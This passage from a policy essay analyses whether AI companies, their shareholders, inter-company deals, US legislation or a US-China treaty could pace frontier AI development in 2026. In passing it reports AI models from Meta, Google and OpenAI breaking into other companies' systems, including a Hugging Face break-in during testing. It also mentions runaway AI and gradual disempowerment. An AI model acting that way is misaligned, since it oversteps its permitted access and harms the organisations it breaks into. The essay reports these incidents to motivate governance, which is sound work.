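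Anthropic also kept selling new models throughout. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before the listing. At the launch of Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that it wanted to slow the development of models that could fully automate AI research, and that current models did not need the same restraint. This position is consistent, and it also meant that the company asked for pacing without giving up the products that brought in its revenue.

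Tech Trenches suspects marketing, because so many of Anthropic's warnings came close to a product launch or a financing event. The order of events is some evidence against this. Anthropic first described the delay among the risks in its prospectus, where it was more likely to deter buyers than attract them. It published its essay about the delay eleven days after the shares started trading, but publishing before the listing would have made more sense if the main aim was to sell the offering. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic really delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

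Outsiders still can't verify how much it moved, and the 14-day wait is just as hard to check. The wait exempts safety and security work, and the company decides which projects qualify. A published log of the jobs that used each new model during its first two weeks would let outsiders judge whether the wait had changed anything.

### The companies that kept going

Meta and Google had much the same reason to slow down, since their models had also broken into other companies' systems. Meta nevertheless released Muse Glimmer, a model anyone can download, on August 10. Google knew about Gemini's break-ins by late July but released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2 and announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. But Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Google at first restricted access to Argon.

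By late October, these two had not obviously gained on OpenAI and Anthropic, as they should have if a pause of a few weeks were ruinous. thezvi rated Opus 5.5 above every other model on sale and doubted that Argon, which was still in evaluations, would match it.

This comparison supports the critics less than it seems to, because the companies that announced pauses in training were in the lead and could lose a few weeks and still be ahead. A company that was behind might lose its remaining customers in that time, or it might have little to lose. No trailing company in the record stopped for weeks on its own, so we can't tell from it which is true.

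Some companies give up the lead for reasons other than safety. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit if either wins. An owner with shares in several competitors loses less when one of them slows down, so she should be more willing to accept it.

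### Who decided

The people running the companies chose all of these delays. No group of shareholders ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop anything, and none publicly forced either to start again. The dispute about disempowerment is over what *owners* can do, so the delays are only indirect evidence.

Anthropic comes closest to a direct test because some of its executives are also large owners. Amodei runs the company, holds a large block of its shares and is one of the founders who together control most of the votes. When he delays a training run, he risks some of his own wealth. Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta, but he mostly chose to continue. They decided differently within the same few months, so competition evidently left them some choice, at least over delays this short.

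Ordinary shareholders had no such choice. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* remarks that Anthropic offered shares to the public while arguing for more concentrated control. Someone who bought shares on November 19 could sell them if she thought the company was too slow or too reckless, but she couldn't change its speed. She accepted the founders' restraint as a risk when she bought the shares.

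OpenAI had no public shareholders when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Sam Altman called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised", and the company put it off until 2027. Being private may have made the decision easier, because OpenAI had no share price to fall when it announced it. If OpenAI makes a similar decision after listing, its executives will face pressure over the share price.

### How long a company could hold out

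The delays of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of the defenders' case, which is that competition prevents a leading company from stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they wanted to do, and both remained among the leaders. But the longest delay, about four months, affected only the release of a model. The pauses in training whose length is known lasted weeks.

Anthropic could probably survive a much longer halt financially. It has committed to pay about $450 billion for computing over seven to ten years, or $45–64 billion a year if the payments are even. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $67 billion a year. If it released no new models and lost a third of that revenue to rivals, it would have about $45 billion left, barely enough to cover the lowest estimate of its annual computing bill. But even with no sales, the money it held in June could cover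 the full computing bill for two to three years if it had no other costs.

Losing its position to rivals would be harder for Anthropic to avoid. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company told investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI and that rivals will beat it if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't limit the pace of that work on its own, apart from steps such as admitting outside evaluators. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice this in time and then stop.

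The start of 2027 could bring a harder test than any in 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei has promised to extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January. If OpenAI or Google had released a clearly better model by then and Anthropic's customers had begun to leave, Anthropic would have to hold back for several more months even though a rival was ahead and its own executives and investors could see the losses. Neither company is known to have done that for so long in 2026.

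## Whether owners can agree to stop together

An owner who won't hold back for months while a rival pulls ahead might do so if the rival had to hold back too. Owners could arrange this by voting as shareholders, making a deal between companies, or getting a law passed. Some rivals are foreign, so owners may also need an agreement between states.

### Selling shares and voting them

The economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared two ways for shareholders to change a company's conduct in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). With exit, they sell their shares in a harmful company. The share price falls, and the lower price attracts investors who care less about the harm. The company may find it a little harder to raise money, but otherwise it carries on with different owners. A shareholder who sells therefore faces the same replacement problem as a supplier who withdraws from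 a market.

Shareholders exercise voice by voting. A vote matters only if it tips the result, and it then changes what the whole company does while the voter pays only her own small part of the cost. Suppose ending a harmful line of business would cost a company $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company loses $100. If she cares about a stranger's dollar a thousandth as much as her own, the net gain of about $200 million to everyone else is worth $200,000 to her, so she votes to end it. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that if most investors care even slightly about other people, voting leads to the best result for society, while selling usually doesn't.

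A founder who owns a tenth of the same company would lose $10 million, and would have to care almost fifty times as much about strangers to vote the same way. This is a problem in frontier AI, where the small shareholders who would lose least by voting for restraint have little say, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote them.

Rivals can also change how a shareholder votes. If they replace 80% of the business the company ends, stopping prevents only $60 million of harm, which is less than the profit the company loses. Much of that profit goes to the rivals' shareholders. A voter who cares about the victims and her fellow shareholders, but not about the owners of other companies, would vote to continue.

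### Investors who own all the competitors

She might vote differently if she owned shares in the rivals too. Economists call it common ownership when the same large investors hold shares in several competing firms. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both press on, while a company that presses on alone earns 4 and leaves its rival with nothing. An investor who owns half of each gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. She gains when either company holds back, whatever the other does, so she has no financial reason to want either to press on.

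The best-known evidence that common owners soften competition comes from airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that tickets on the average American route cost 3 to 7% more than they would if the airlines had separate owners. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which increased the overlap in airline ownership more on some routes than on others, for reasons that had little to do with air fares.

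Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result in 2022. The usual measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's market share on a route, and they found that the market shares produced the link with prices. Since prices and market shares affect each other, the link doesn't show that shared owners raised fares. Common ownership also has a limited effect in the theoretical model in *Characteristics Design* (2026), because each firm keeps its own market power even when it takes other firms' profits into account.

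Index funds own shares in most of the big listed AI companies, so the industry has common ownership. But the same funds own Nvidia, which sells more chips when AI companies race, and thousands of businesses that would like cheaper AI labour. So it's far from clear that an investor with shares across the whole market would make more money from a slower race. She would have a selfish reason to want one, though, if she thought the race might end in a disaster that wiped out her whole portfolio.

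Investors who act on that reason may end up in court. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to cut coal production. In 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The firms denied any coordination, but the alleged conduct is almost exactly what a common owner would have to do to restrain AI companies.

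Shareholder proposals on AI have been much more modest. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to publish reports on their use of AI and their ethical guidelines for it. Both proposals failed, but they won about 37.5% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for proposals that management opposes. Neither would have required the company to stop any use of AI.

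### A deal between companies

The companies could also make the deal themselves. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage. His essay links to an open letter on pacing from employees of AI companies. Employees' support could matter a lot, given how quickly OpenAI's staff defeated its board in 2023.

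WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that other leaders responded with support. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all said they supported slowing down, though they disagreed about how to do it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, calls for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

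Around the same time, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. The customers say this will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, but this rule doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own. So the customers would have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives' praise for the same essay is far from enough to show that.

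Still, public statements can help companies coordinate without meeting in secret. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (2021) found that US airlines offered about 2% fewer seats on routes where all the older carriers had talked to investors about "capacity discipline". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has warned that such openness can give firms a common target and let them check that the others are sticking to it. Companies that want to pace AI together need both, so it is hard for them to do this without looking like a cartel.

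Good intentions might not protect AI companies in court if they agree to slow down together. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that blamed competition to defend a private slowdown would be making much the same argument. They may, however, lobby together for a law, as the Staffordshire potters did in 1863. The court has protected such lobbying since 1961.

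Smaller companies object that a freeze would keep the leaders in front. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that if everyone freezes, whoever has the strongest model that day will dominate the market. He puts the institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint about any blanket slowdown that companies arrange privately.

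Whether they are right depends on who has to stop. If only the leaders pause for three months, a company six months behind can cut the gap to three months, but if everyone pauses, the gap stays at six. An agreement that exempts followers is therefore fairer to them, but it can't last much longer than it takes them to catch up. An agreement that includes them could last longer, but they would have good reason to oppose it.

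In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but objects that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can change its mind whenever the plan gets in its way. He points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom an AI company invites in, by contrast, might be hoping for a job there at several times their salary. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, which paid it well.

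OpenAI has also said that companies can't do this alone. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as collective action by frontier companies combined with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

### A law that covers everyone

A law can change the payoffs. In the two-company example, each company earns 1 more by pressing on, whatever the other does. If the state fines a company more than 1 for pressing on, each does better by holding back, and neither has to trust the other.

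In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for such a law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
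4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. Companies have to meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

Lifland supports the first three and likes the fourth, though he wants a longer wait. Instead of the last, he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Companies will contest officials' decisions to block models as unsafe, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. A cap is easier to enforce because inspectors would count chips and hours, though they would still have to tell research apart from other uses.

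OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before crossing each limit.

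OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would let the law decide, but OpenAI's proposal, as it stands, depends on companies agreeing with each other, so it has the same difficulties as a private deal.

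The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump has refused to support a slowdown, writing that fears of AI going rogue are overblown and that only China is happy about them.

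Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Several bills would do part of what Amodei asks for.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make companies keep the ability to shut systems down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July |
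| FRONTIER Act | Set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |
| Senate draft of September | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | No law has followed |
| Casar and Sanders bill | Ban superintelligence | No law has followed |

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if the operator sells access to them, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, and the ordinary maximum is $2 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $183 million a day, so for a company in its position the maximum fines would be roughly 11% and 1% of revenue. The larger fine would hurt, but a company that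 thought its lead was worth more might pay it.

The bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the event that made it topical. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Much of the argument in Congress is about whether federal rules should override stricter state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers in the areas it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's revised outline would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't accepted the changes. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft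 would override state laws. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted to override. There is some hope of getting those votes, because more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and some Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills.

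None of these bills would help the freight company owner who wants to spare her small suppliers. Her rivals are ordinary businesses that use AI, and there may be thousands of them. She needs a rule about how large buyers treat small sellers. Legislatures do pass such rules. For example, since 2019 EU law has forbidden big food buyers to cancel orders for perishable goods at the last minute. The critics can fairly cite this as a way for owners to escape competitive pressure without negotiating with every rival, as long as the state still responds to the people who ask for the rule.

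### Washington and Beijing

American law can't make a Chinese company slow down. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

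Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, also wants to coordinate with China, but as one step among several and while keeping export controls on chips. He and Lifland differ partly because they disagree about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Amodei also thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Chip controls might lengthen that lead, and Chinese companies might slow down somewhat with less to copy, but even with that help, it would be hard to gain a year or two without China's cooperation.

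An agreement also has to survive cheating. Amodei says it must either be possible to verify very reliably, or be so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten anyone's military survival. In Katja Grace's "safety-or-suicide race", two governments would each want to hold back if they could be sure the other was doing so, and good inspections might be enough. If one of them thought the danger was small, it would also need a penalty or a reward to hold back.

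Inspectors would have to look beyond China's borders, because Chinese developers have been able to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The US Commerce Department addressed this loophole with an interim rule on November 16.

The two governments have agreed to much less so far. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced further talks and a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, has proposed negotiating a freeze on training and releasing new models until both countries can ensure that people stay in control.

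### Why the ozone treaty worked

Climate policy gives some support to both the pessimistic defender and the more hopeful critic. The UN Environment Programme says that when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Its 2025 estimate for current policies was 2.8°C. This is progress, though cheaper solar power probably explains some of it, and 2.8°C is still well above the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

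The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better. It limited chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it only required countries to halve CFCs by the end of the century, but they later tightened it. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it banned.

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
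|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone who burns fuel | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Close to ready in 1987 | Good for electricity, poor for some industries | None for the most capable models |
| Detecting cheats | Factories and air samples | Fuel statistics and satellites | Data centres are visible, but their work isn't |
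| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade with members | Almost none | Possibly loss of access to chips |

The United States had a reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. By the American government's estimates, cutting them unilaterally would have cost the country about $21 billion and brought it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In 2007 the law professor Cass Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty for which he cited estimates of about $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits to the United States. On the American side, the incentive trap that climate negotiators faced was mostly absent from the ozone talks.

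The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, so a country couldn't stay out and take over the export market that members had abandoned. A fund helped poorer members pay to phase out CFCs. The United States and its allies could similarly sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted limits, although this would give China another reason to make its own.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. An industry leader's self-interest can therefore help get a worthwhile agreement signed, provided somebody else enforces it, though Karpf's argument might suggest that such self-interest makes the agreement worthless.

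AI differs most from CFCs in whether substitutes exist and whether cheating can be detected. Refrigerators still worked without CFCs, but a government that gives up the most capable AI has nothing equivalent to use in its place. Breaches of the ozone rules could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about a year emissions had dropped sharply. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, and from outside a data centre it can look much like any other heavy use of the chips.

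A treaty with good inspections could limit the training of new models, as Rice's freeze would. It wouldn't stop companies from handing more of their managers' decisions to the models they already have, which is the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
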